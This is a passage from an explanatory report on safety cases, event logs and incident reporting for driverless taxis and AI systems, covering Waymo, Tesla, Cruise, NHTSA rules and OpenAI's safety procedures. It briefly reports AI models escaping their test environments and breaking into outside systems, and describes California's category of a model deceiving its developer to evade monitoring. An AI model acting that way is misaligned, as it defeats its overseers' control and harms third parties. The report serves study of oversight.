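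Waymo does the analysis itself, but outsiders can check much of it. The company counts crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and it publishes the report numbers so that other researchers can repeat the count. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* also accepted an earlier study covering 56.7 million miles, in which Waymo found a 92% reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93% in the latest analysis.

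Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to show whether their death rate is lower than that of human drivers. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. Even if none of the three serious crashes was fatal, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the human average that Kalra and Paddock used. If one was fatal, the bound would be about 1.75. The human average also includes motorways and country roads, so it is a poor comparison for city taxis.

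Past mileage is also an uncertain guide to safety in new conditions. The 3/*n* bound assumes a constant failure rate, but Waymo updates its software, is testing the Hyundai Ioniq 5 as a new vehicle, and plans to run driverless cars in Denver, where winters are snowier than in any of the five areas in its data. The miles are not fully independent either, because one bad update could put the same fault in every car at once. Even a low average failure rate would not show why a particular crash happened.

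### Safety cases for AI models

Developers of general-purpose AI have started to adopt the method. OpenAI did so after two of its systems got out of their test environments in 2026. In July, models under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, and in September a research model gained limited internet access.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because more capable models behave in new and complex ways. Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the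 run, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards at three stages: research, use by staff and public release. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that also covers its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model, according to a Japanese summary (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). An internal advisory group can check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

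Naming the managers who must answer for a run helps with the problem of many hands. But these managers answer to colleagues and a board committee, so a regulator or court would still need to obtain the safety case before it could question OpenAI about it. Outside testers examine the most capable models before public release, although testing a model is different from reviewing the argument for releasing it.

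Developers also learn less from counting a chatbot's failures than from counting a taxi's. If testers send 10,000 harmful requests and the model refuses them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the model could still fail 300 times in a million similar requests. The bound also holds only if later requests resemble those in the test, and attackers search for requests that the model won't refuse.

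### The author's bias

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, made the main objection to safety cases in a 2020 paper that Favarò and colleagues discuss. People whose task is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and neglect contrary evidence. They may write the case after the decision to go ahead. Drawing the argument as a tree of separate claims can make this worse, because accidents often arise from interactions between parts of a system.

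In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" and had missed the design flaws that led to the fire.

Favarò and colleagues accept that Leveson's criticism may apply to Waymo too, and describe several precautions. Waymo's template has a column for the limits of each argument and another for counter-arguments. The safety experts who write the case are independent of the teams that developed and ran the tests. Those teams check the text for accuracy, and a further internal reviewer looks for bias. Favarò and colleagues also hope that publishing the method will ease concerns about selective reporting.

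These precautions should help, but all of those reviewers work for Waymo. The counter-argument column is for recording why Waymo rejected each alternative, so it has no natural place for an objection that Waymo could not answer. The limitations column could include one, but outsiders cannot see what Waymo wrote there. A stronger remedy would be to give an outside reviewer the evidence and the job of refuting the case, just as each side's lawyer in court challenges the other's one-sided argument.

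Another reply to Leveson is that even a biased safety case may be better than a company simply declaring its product safe. The safety case includes reasons, which give critics much more to challenge.

### Self-certification and the Cybercab

In the United States, car manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. They do not need a safety case, and no authority has to approve a model before it goes on sale, as is required in the EU. The regulator, NHTSA, can ask for the supporting evidence later. This works reasonably well where a standard sets a physical test, such as one for stopping distance, because NHTSA can buy a car and repeat the test. But the standards mainly cover equipment and crash protection, so a car can meet them even if its software drives badly.

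Self-certification is harder to check when the manufacturer has decided that a standard does not apply. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with its Cybercab, a two-seat taxi that has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It put dozens on the streets, according to an Associated Press story in NOTUS, *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026). Tesla had told NHTSA that the cars complied with all "applicable" standards. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit query, AQ26002, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to the opening document, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine the process and technical data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply.

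Tesla could argue that mirrors exist to help a human driver see, so a car with no human driver does not need them. A critic could reply that a manufacturer should not decide alone which rules its product is exempt from. In a safety case, Tesla would have to set out its reasoning and the alternatives it rejected, whereas a certificate need only state the conclusion.

Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, also has a vehicle without a steering wheel, but it petitioned NHTSA for an exemption. Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that the agency approved limited commercial service in July 2026. In Tesla's favour, Stan adds that self-certification is the normal procedure in the United States and that NHTSA is already proposing to drop the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that only software can drive. An audit query is not a finding that Tesla broke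 a rule. But Zoox had to persuade the regulator before it began the service, while the regulator started examining Tesla's reasons only once the taxis were carrying passengers.

Regulators could combine the two approaches. In 2021 Waymo proposed that US regulation should begin with manufacturers certifying their own detailed safety cases, and the NTSB has called for mandatory safety self-assessments. Either rule would make a company write down its safety argument before a crash. But if the company only had to declare to NHTSA that it had a safety case, the agency would still have to open an inquiry to read it.

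## Logs and event recorders

To find out what a system did on a particular day, investigators need a log, an automatic time-stamped record of what the system received, computed and did. A log has an advantage over model cards and safety cases because software fills it in before anyone knows there will be a crash to explain, though people still decide in advance what it records.

### What a log has to contain

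Suppose the taxi that hit Molly was travelling at 40 km/h, and that it kept a simple record of speed and braking as well as a fuller log of what its software was doing.

| Seconds before impact | Speed and brakes | Distance to Molly | Software's label for her | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 40 km/h, off | 44 m | Shadow | Keep speed |
| 2.0 | 40 km/h, off | 21 m | Shadow | Keep speed |
| 0.8 | 40 km/h, off | 8 m | Pedestrian | Brake fully |
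| 0.5 | 40 km/h, on | 5 m | Pedestrian | Brake fully |
| 0 | 27 km/h, on | 0 m | Pedestrian | Brake fully |

If the log recorded only speed and braking, investigators would learn only that the car held its speed until half a second before the impact and then braked. At least five explanations would fit. A dirty camera may have given the software no image of Molly. The software may have had a good image and mislabelled it, or recognised her and predicted that she would wait at the kerb. It may have ordered full braking in good time, but the brakes responded late. Or a remote operator may have told the car to carry on. Different people could be responsible in each case, from the staff who clean the cameras to the company that supplied the brakes.

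A full log can distinguish them if it contains the right entries. Stored camera images show whether Molly was visible, and the labels show how the software classified her. The planned path shows what the software predicted she would do. Investigators can compare the braking command with the response of the brakes, which here took a normal 0.3 seconds. A record of messages from remote staff, or of a safety driver's use of the controls, shows whether a person intervened.

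The labels also show how much the mistake mattered. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and then slow the taxi by 7 metres per second every second, it needs about 12 metres to stop. It would have stopped before reaching Molly if the software had labelled her correctly about 1.2 seconds or more before the impact.

The log should also record the software version, because the company may update the car the next day. With that version and the stored images, engineers can run the same decision again. The clocks in all the components also need to agree. If the brake controller's clock ran 0.4 seconds slow, the brakes would seem to have come on 0.1 seconds before the software recognised Molly, and investigators might spend weeks looking for a person who pressed a pedal.

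Investigators of the Tempe crash had a log that included the software's labels for the objects it detected. The log of an AI agent that sends emails or runs code needs much the same entries, with tool use recorded instead of braking. No general rule requires such a detailed log. The closest rules are Part 563 of the US vehicle regulations, UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, and Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the EU's AI Act. Researchers have also proposed an "ethical black box" for robots.

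| | Main contents | Window and rate | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 563 | Speed, accelerator, brake pedal, seat belt, airbags | 5 seconds at 2 readings a second, rising to 20 seconds at 10 | Permanent after an airbag crash; later events can overwrite other records |
| UN Regulation 157 | Who was driving, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, collisions | One entry per event, accurate to a second | Until newer entries fill the memory |
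| EU AI Act | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Mostly the provider's choice | At least six months |
| Ethical black box (draft) | Sensor readings, motor commands, optionally decisions | The maker's choice | Until newer entries fill the memory |

### The crash recorder in American cars

No US law requires a car to have an event data recorder, but NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 have one that meets Part 563. The recorder keeps the last few seconds of data in temporary memory, continually overwriting older data. It copies those seconds to permanent memory if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds or an airbag fires. A capacitor supplies the power in case the crash has cut off the battery.

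This trigger suits collisions between cars, but hitting a pedestrian barely slows a car. By conservation of momentum, an 1,800 kg taxi that hits a 25 kg child at 27 km/h loses less than half a km/h. Braking slows it by about another 4 km/h in 150 milliseconds. Unless an airbag fired, the recorder might keep nothing about Molly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, suggested that automatic emergency braking should also trigger the recorder. NHTSA replied that this was outside the scope of its rule.

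Part 563 also assumes a human driver. The text of the regulation, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2023), bases the brake entry on whether someone has pressed the pedal and defines the accelerator entry as the acceleration the driver requested. Under a literal reading, the brake entry could be "off" while software was braking hard. The definition of a recorder also excludes audio and video.

The 2024 rule lengthened the record of speed, pedal use and, where the car records them, steering and stability control from 5 seconds to 20, and raised the number of readings of each from 11 to 201. Researchers at Virginia Tech found that the 5-second record missed the start of the driver's steering in 64% to 88% of crashes, depending on the type of crash. They estimated that 20 seconds would cover the driver's actions in 90% of cases. SAE, an engineering society, objected that the cars in the study lacked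 modern safety features, and General Motors said that the eight seconds its newest recorder keeps were more than enough. Under NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), most manufacturers will phase in the change between September 2028 and September 2031.

For a crash like Molly's, the new rule would add 190 readings of the car's speed but no label. The NTSB told NHTSA that understanding crashes involving driver-assistance systems would require more kinds of data. NHTSA agreed that such data might help, but said Congress had asked only how long recorders should record.

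### Automated driving and the AI Act

*UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, covers cars that steer and control their own speed while a driver stays ready to take over. These cars must carry a data storage system that logs each time the automation switches on or off, the car asks the driver to take over, the driver overrides the automation, or an emergency manoeuvre or collision occurs. Each entry has a date and time, with a reason where appropriate, and investigators must be able to identify the software version.

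These entries are good evidence of who was driving, which is often the first dispute after a crash. In Molly's case they would show that the software was in control, that it began an emergency manoeuvre and that the car hit something, but they would not include the word "shadow". The clock only has to be accurate to a second, so the last three rows of the table above could have the same timestamp, though the entries must still show their order.

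According to session records on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the UN working group on data storage designed the system mainly to monitor safety and identify when automation was in control, rather than to assign liability. Its successor may go further. A UN forum has adopted global rules for fully automated driving (AutoTechInsight, *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*). *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes work on a new set of data for those rules, with incident investigation as one explicit purpose.

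The AI Act covers many more kinds of system but gives less detail. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people spot risks, monitor the system after sale and check how deployers are using it. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result.

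Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other laws, such as those on data protection, provide otherwise. Six months is short for harm that emerges slowly. A job applicant may learn only after a year that a recruitment system was rejecting most older candidates, and by then the employer may have deleted the log of her case. The EU has postponed both these duties and the technical file requirement, and both will mostly not apply to driverless taxis.

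### The ethical black box and a staged accident

In 2017 Alan Winfield, a roboticist, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist, proposed that robots should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. They called it an ethical black box because they thought it would be unethical to use a robot without one. An aircraft recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020). The robot version would likewise keep the most recent data, including what the robot sensed, the commands it sent to its motors, where its joints actually moved, and its AI's high-level decisions.

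*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot change how the robot behaves. Each entry about the robot's operation gives the time on both the robot's clock and the recorder's, which would help investigators notice an error like the one in the brake controller. Molly's investigators would most want the field for a decision and the reason for it, but the draft makes that field optional.

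The RoboTIPS research project set out to test the black box in staged accidents with real robots, human actors and real investigators. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one staged in Bristol in February 2024. Volunteers played warehouse staff and a paramedic. The volunteer playing "Paul" wore a powered exoskeleton that helps its user lift loads, and a member of the project team played the manufacturer's expert.

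In the story, Paul scuffles with a co-worker, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike believes Paul used his exoskeleton's strength to push him, and Paul denies it. Against his manager's advice, Paul goes back to work without a supervisor. A box then falls on his face and knocks him out. Paul says the exoskeleton stopped responding, but the manager suspects Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

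Two investigators arrived after the performance, knowing only what type of robot was involved. They inspected the scene and the exoskeleton, interviewed everyone, and then examined the log, which recorded 12 values a second. Half of those values came from the muscle sensors and the decisions based on them, but a real fault that day prevented the recorder from capturing any muscle readings.

The log was most useful in explaining the second accident. All its values dropped to zero at the moment Paul was hurt, which supported his account that the machine had stopped working. The organisers had in fact cut the power as part of the plan. The log recorded no arm movement by the exoskeleton during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul had not pushed Mike, but the investigators could not be confident without the muscle readings.

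Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss, but note that a broken recorder could produce the same zeros. They recommend a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that the robot has power and is working. The investigators found the data hard to interpret and had no exoskeleton specialist to ask. Afterwards they wished they had read the log before the interviews so they could have asked better questions, but they warned that a log can mislead because it records only part of what happened.

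The exercise shows how a recorder can help decide between two witnesses. It was performed only once, and no second team tried to solve the case without the log, so it does not measure how often a recorder would help. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had helped write the project's 2020 framework for investigating robot accidents.

### Detecting changes to a log

A company that expects blame has a reason to edit its log. UN Regulation 157 requires adequate protection against manipulation but does not specify how to provide it. Under the draft black box standard, each entry includes a checksum, a short number calculated from the entry's contents. This catches accidental damage, but a forger can change the entry and calculate a new checksum.

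A hash chain makes forgery harder by linking the entries. A hash function H turns any text into a short code, and each code in the chain depends on the one before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means writing one item directly after the other. In a version that can be checked by hand, H is the remainder after division by 997, and the chain starts at 100. Each entry has three digits. The first two give the time (60 means 6.0 seconds past the minute), and the last is 1 for "shadow" or 2 for "pedestrian". The entries below match the first three rows of Molly's log.

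| Entry | Meaning | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 601 | 6.0 s, shadow | 100601 = 100 × 997 + 901 | 901 |
| 801 | 8.0 s, shadow | 901801 = 904 × 997 + 513 | 513 |
| 922 | 9.2 s, pedestrian | 513922 = 515 × 997 + 467 | 467 |

Suppose the taxi company wants to blame the brake supplier. It changes the second entry from 801 to 802, so that the software seems to have recognised Molly two seconds before the impact. Anyone who recalculates the hash for that entry now gets 514 instead of the stored 513. If the company replaces 513 with 514, the third hash comes out as 470 instead of 467. The company can replace that too, which makes the whole chain consistent again. The forgery fails only if somebody outside the company, such as a regulator or an insurer, already holds the original 467.

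With this toy function, a forger could easily find a different entry that leaves the same remainder. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are designed to make this infeasible.

A hash chain does not check whether entries are accurate, so if the software records a false label, the chain preserves it. A company can also delete entries from the end of a log without breaking the chain, because the remaining entries still form a valid one. An outsider can detect this only by holding a later hash or knowing how many entries there should be. The chain also cannot reveal an event that the system never logged. In a fictional case that Winfield and colleagues use to illustrate their method, an elderly woman called Rose falls at home and her care robot does not raise the alarm. The robot's log has no entry for the fall because the robot never detected it. Investigators learn of the fall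 from Rose and her neighbour, and a cleaner's account of wiping the robot with disinfectant explains its damaged sensors. Heartbeat entries would show that a recorder had stopped, but they would not have revealed the fall, because Rose's robot was still logging its requests for help with its lost connection.

### Storage, trade secrets and privacy

The longer record in American crash recorders needs very little extra memory, at most 2,660 bytes for two crashes by NHTSA's count. Manufacturers replied that it is harder to save the data after the power fails, which can require larger capacitors and a new circuit board. NHTSA puts the cost at $0.87 to $2.20 per recorder. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, estimated $5.40 per vehicle plus $8.4 million in development for each manufacturer. NHTSA could not say how many lives the extra data would save.

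Manufacturers had a strong bargaining position because the recorders are voluntary. The Alliance warned that some companies might switch theirs off if they could not meet the original deadline of September 2027. In 2024 NHTSA said it did not share that concern, but in 2026 it cited the same risk when it postponed the deadline. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that the changes needed only minor software updates and a little memory.

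Logs with video are much larger. Ten cameras that each produce 5 megabits a second would fill 22.5 gigabytes an hour. Keeping only the 20 seconds before a crash would take just 125 megabytes, but the footage would be saved only if a trigger detected the crash, including one in which the car hit a child.

Companies may also fear that logs will expose trade secrets. An entry such as "shadow, 8.0 seconds" reveals little to a competitor about how a model works, though planned paths and confidence thresholds could reveal more. One solution is to limit who sees the logs. NHTSA already lets companies that comment on its rules submit a confidential version of their comments along with a redacted one for the public. A company can also commit itself to a log's contents without handing over the log, by giving a regulator the latest hash from its hash chain.

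Privacy is a more serious objection. The Alliance argued that 20 seconds of data would capture much driver behaviour unrelated to the crash. NHTSA replied that recorders hold no personally identifiable data and overwrite everything except the seconds around a qualifying crash. That answer is fair for speed and pedal readings but would not work for a care robot that stores sound and pictures from someone's home. Such a robot needs stricter limits on what it keeps and who can see it.

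NHTSA also pointed to the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, which makes the data in a crash recorder the property of the car's owner or lessee. Others need the owner's consent, a court order or another legal exception to retrieve it. The law protects private motorists from insurers and the police. But a driverless taxi usually belongs to the company that runs it, so the company that Molly's parents want to question would control the evidence. Tesla's control of its crash data has led to similar disputes.

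## Disclosing what happened after a harm

The argument's second premise is that records reach an outsider after a harm. Investigators can use a log only if the company that holds it hands it over. Regulators have tried to ensure that records get out by requiring companies to report certain events within days, often long before anyone sues or opens an investigation.

### Crash reports in the United States

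For automated vehicles, the main American disclosure rule is a standing order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. It binds roughly a hundred named companies, including carmakers, software suppliers and operators of driverless taxis. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers automated driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road.

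A crash falls under the order if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Without that 30-second window, a company could leave out crashes in which the driver took over one second before the collision.

A company must report a crash within five days if it killed someone or sent someone to hospital, if an airbag deployed, or if any vehicle involved struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needed a tow truck. The company must include less serious crashes of these systems in a report due in the middle of the following month if the damage will probably exceed $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or crashed on its own. Less serious crashes with driver assistance don't have to be reported. The company whose taxi hit Molly would have five days to report the crash.

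The five days start when the company has "notice", which NHTSA defines very broadly. A lawsuit or a newspaper story is enough, and the company may not wait to verify the allegation. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost the company up to $27,874 a day for each violation, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The 2025 version eased the reporting requirements. Companies previously had only one day to report the worst crashes, had to update their reports at set intervals even when they had learned nothing new, and had to file every month even when they had no crashes. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates that the work will take companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319.

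In that notice, from May 2026, NHTSA asked to keep collecting the reports for three more years. It left the order unchanged and rejected most of the changes proposed in fourteen public comments. For example, it will not ask for mileage, so the public can count a company's crashes but cannot calculate its crash rate from the reports alone. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and not a scorecard, and says it can ask for mileage if it investigates. It also plans to make the order a permanent regulation. The current version expires in April 2028.

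### Blacked-out narratives

NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company may claim three of the answers as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. The narrative is the only place where the company describes what happened in its own words.

For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of automated vehicles to withhold every crash narrative in full, according to *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* by Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles. Tesla has since released all 17 narratives, and Electrek judged that the automated system was not to blame for most of the crashes. In at least two, a remote operator was driving the car, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Withholding the narratives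 did not help Tesla in those two cases, because readers of the redacted reports could easily have blamed the software.

Tesla still redacts the crash narrative in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports, by Electrek's count, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs. The other companies' disclosures suggest that crash descriptions do not usually contain trade secrets. NHTSA sees the full text, so the redactions mainly affect researchers, journalists and other drivers.

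Even the public fields can contain errors. NHTSA warns on its data page that under earlier versions of the order, some companies reported driver assistance as automated driving, and others did the reverse.

### Serious incidents and critical safety incidents

Reporting duties for other kinds of AI are newer. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that these duties rest on different definitions of an incident. The table compares three legal duties with the best-known voluntary database.

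| | What must have happened | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's order | A physical impact causing damage or injury, with automation on in the last 30 seconds | Five days, or the middle of the next month | Left out |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Left out |
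| California's SB 53 | One of four listed events, three of which require actual harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only some cases of deception by a model |
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | None | Included |

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems. The EU has postponed most of these providers' other duties until December 2027 or later. The article's clause on fundamental rights also covers harms that involve no physical injury or damage. For example, if a recruitment system rejected older applicants in breach of equality law, the provider would have to report it, but would first have to notice the discrimination.

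SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report four types of "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury. The second is harm caused when a catastrophic risk materialises, and the third is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The fourth, which can occur without any harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Such deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

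With this wording, if thieves copied a dangerous model's weights but had not yet used them, the developer would have nothing to report under the first heading, even though a warning would help most at that point. A model's escape from its test environment that hurt nobody would have to be reported only if the model had also deceived its developer and materially increased the risk of catastrophe. It isn't clear that either of the two escapes by OpenAI models in 2026 would have qualified.

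New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of a safety incident. An earlier version of the bill, as Sidhu and colleagues note, tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The adopted definition also covers smaller harms and, in one category, events that occur before any harm.

### Near misses

Suppose the taxi had braked a little earlier, and Molly had jumped backwards, fallen on the kerb and broken her wrist. No vehicle would have touched her or anything else, so the incident would not count as a crash under NHTSA's definition, and the company would not have to report it even though its software had misclassified a child as a shadow.

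Aviation and other mature industries collect reports of near misses because near misses are far more common than accidents and often have the same causes. Suppose a taxi brakes dangerously late for a hundred children for every one it hits. A regulator that receives reports only of collisions will not learn of the fault until a child is hurt, but reports of late braking could let it act much sooner. According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI has no widely adopted system for reporting near misses.

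Some comments on NHTSA's order asked it to require reports of near misses. NHTSA replied that this would increase the burden on companies. It already expects 9,574 reports and updates a year, and if there were a hundred near misses for each crash, the total would approach a million. No agency could read that many. NHTSA could instead ask for a monthly count, such as the number of times a car braked at full force within five metres of a pedestrian, and request the logs behind any count that rose. The threshold would need some debate, since a cautious car that often brakes hard might look worse than a reckless one that doesn't brake at all.

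NHTSA also gets information from drivers' complaints and press stories, and the order says the agency may open an investigation because of an event that was not a crash.

### What voluntary databases add

Where no law requires a report, the public record depends largely on volunteers. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and keeps a leaderboard to encourage more. The OECD's incidents monitor gathers cases from reputable news media. The AIAAIC Repository includes publicly known events that caused harm or could have.

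These databases cover systems that no reporting law mentions, such as chatbots and face recognition in shops, and they let people other than the developer record harms. Outside reports matter because developers miss many problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI services in the cloud in which people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Developers can also learn from a database that someone else's product has already failed in a way theirs might.

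But a volunteer writing an entry on Molly's injury could report only that a driverless taxi hit a child at dusk, with a link to the local paper. The word "shadow" is in a log on the company's server, and a volunteer cannot demand that log. Harms that never reach the news tend not to reach the databases either, so dramatic harms are overrepresented relative to common ones.

Trends in the totals also require great caution, because a rise in entries may reflect more harm, more use of AI or more interest from journalists. The databases also lack an agreed definition of a single incident. If one faulty model wrongly refuses 5,000 people a loan, that could count as one incident or 5,000. The AI Incident Database offers several schemes for classifying its entries, but nobody has yet applied any of them to the whole collection.

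### Cruise and the second movement

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi, and fled. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors (GM). The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so it then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise had good records, including a video from the car's cameras that showed the whole event. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, including some who were about to brief officials. That day Cruise met with the mayor's office, NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and others. In the early meetings, its staff did not mention the car's second movement to the regulators. They tried to play the video, but a poor internet connection interfered. NHTSA's officials did not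 see the part that showed the dragging, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

The same afternoon, Cruise sent NHTSA its one-day report under the standing order. The report was supposed to describe events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left out the dragging, and did so again in a further report ten days after the accident. Cruise had also sent NHTSA the full video within hours of the meeting, so the agency had both the false account and the evidence against it from the first day.

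Cruise gave journalists less information. It showed them a video that ended just before its taxi hit the woman, and told them, correctly, that the Nissan had caused the accident.

On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars. It complained that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel the next day to find out what had gone wrong. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. Cruise (2024) filed the resulting review with the California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates its taxis.

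Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had meant to tell the officials everything by playing the video and letting it "speak for itself". Cruise's staff assumed that officials would see the dragging and ask about it. The firm blamed a "myopic" concern with correcting news stories that said the taxi, not the Nissan, had hit the woman first. The review is unusually detailed about who knew what at which hour, and few regulators could have read that many internal messages in three months.

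Quinn Emanuel's report should be read with care, for some reasons that the firm itself gives. The lawyers did not interview the officials who said that Cruise had misled them. They could not establish which video Cruise had shown the DMV, or whether particular employees had opened photographs that revealed the second movement. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that the firm's clients were Cruise and GM jointly, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. The report states that Cruise finally described the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA "at the urging of GM", but not who at GM urged it or why. Cruise published an engineering consultancy's technical analysis with so many redactions that readers cannot learn how many cameras the car had.

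Smith thinks Cruise's worst conduct was towards the press. The company had already told reporters part of the story, but it decided not to correct its first statement, and its head of communications said at the time that it had no obligation to share anything with them.

The criminal case had a harsher outcome for Cruise than the review. In November 2024 Cruise admitted providing a false record to NHTSA with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. This admission is hard to reconcile with the view that Cruise merely trusted too much in a video, although the company could have intended to be open in a meeting and still been deliberately evasive in a form. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, run a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. In return, prosecutors deferred the case for three years and can revive it if Cruise breaks the terms. The U.S. Attorney's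 Office gave Cruise credit for its cooperation, including its decision to publish the internal review.

Cruise also agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty and paid the Public Utilities Commission $112,500. The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company of its size. The suspension did far more damage. Cruise dismissed nearly a quarter of its staff, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

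This case makes one of NHTSA's 2025 changes look worse. Cruise disclosed the dragging in a 30-day report, which the old order required even if there was nothing new to report. The present order requires an update only when a company receives materially new or different information, and Cruise could have argued that it had none, because it had known about the dragging since the first morning. The order does tell companies to contact NHTSA if they learn that a report contains an error, and the original omission would still be a violation, but Cruise would not have had to describe the crash again after a month.

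### Benavides v. Tesla

The regulator in San Francisco had the evidence almost immediately, but the family in *Benavides v. Tesla* had to recover theirs from a computer.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Chevrolet. She died, and he was severely injured.

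Within minutes the car sent Tesla's servers a "collision snapshot", video and other data from the moments around the crash, and then deleted its own copy, leaving Tesla with the only complete one. When lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family asked for the snapshot, Tesla said it did not have it. Experts working for the plaintiffs eventually copied the memory of the car's Autopilot computer, recovered data about the crash and found signs that the upload had succeeded. Tesla then located the snapshot on its servers. Its lawyers called the company's handling of the data clumsy and denied that it had hidden anything.

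Outsiders have no good way to tell whether the company mishandled the data or concealed it. A large company can lose track of one file among millions, and deleting the local copy after an upload is an ordinary way to save space. Either way, the plaintiffs needed an expert who could read a damaged computer's memory. Otherwise, they would have gone to trial without the best evidence of what Autopilot had detected.

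Tesla argued that McGee was to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and was not looking at the road. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has said it will appeal.

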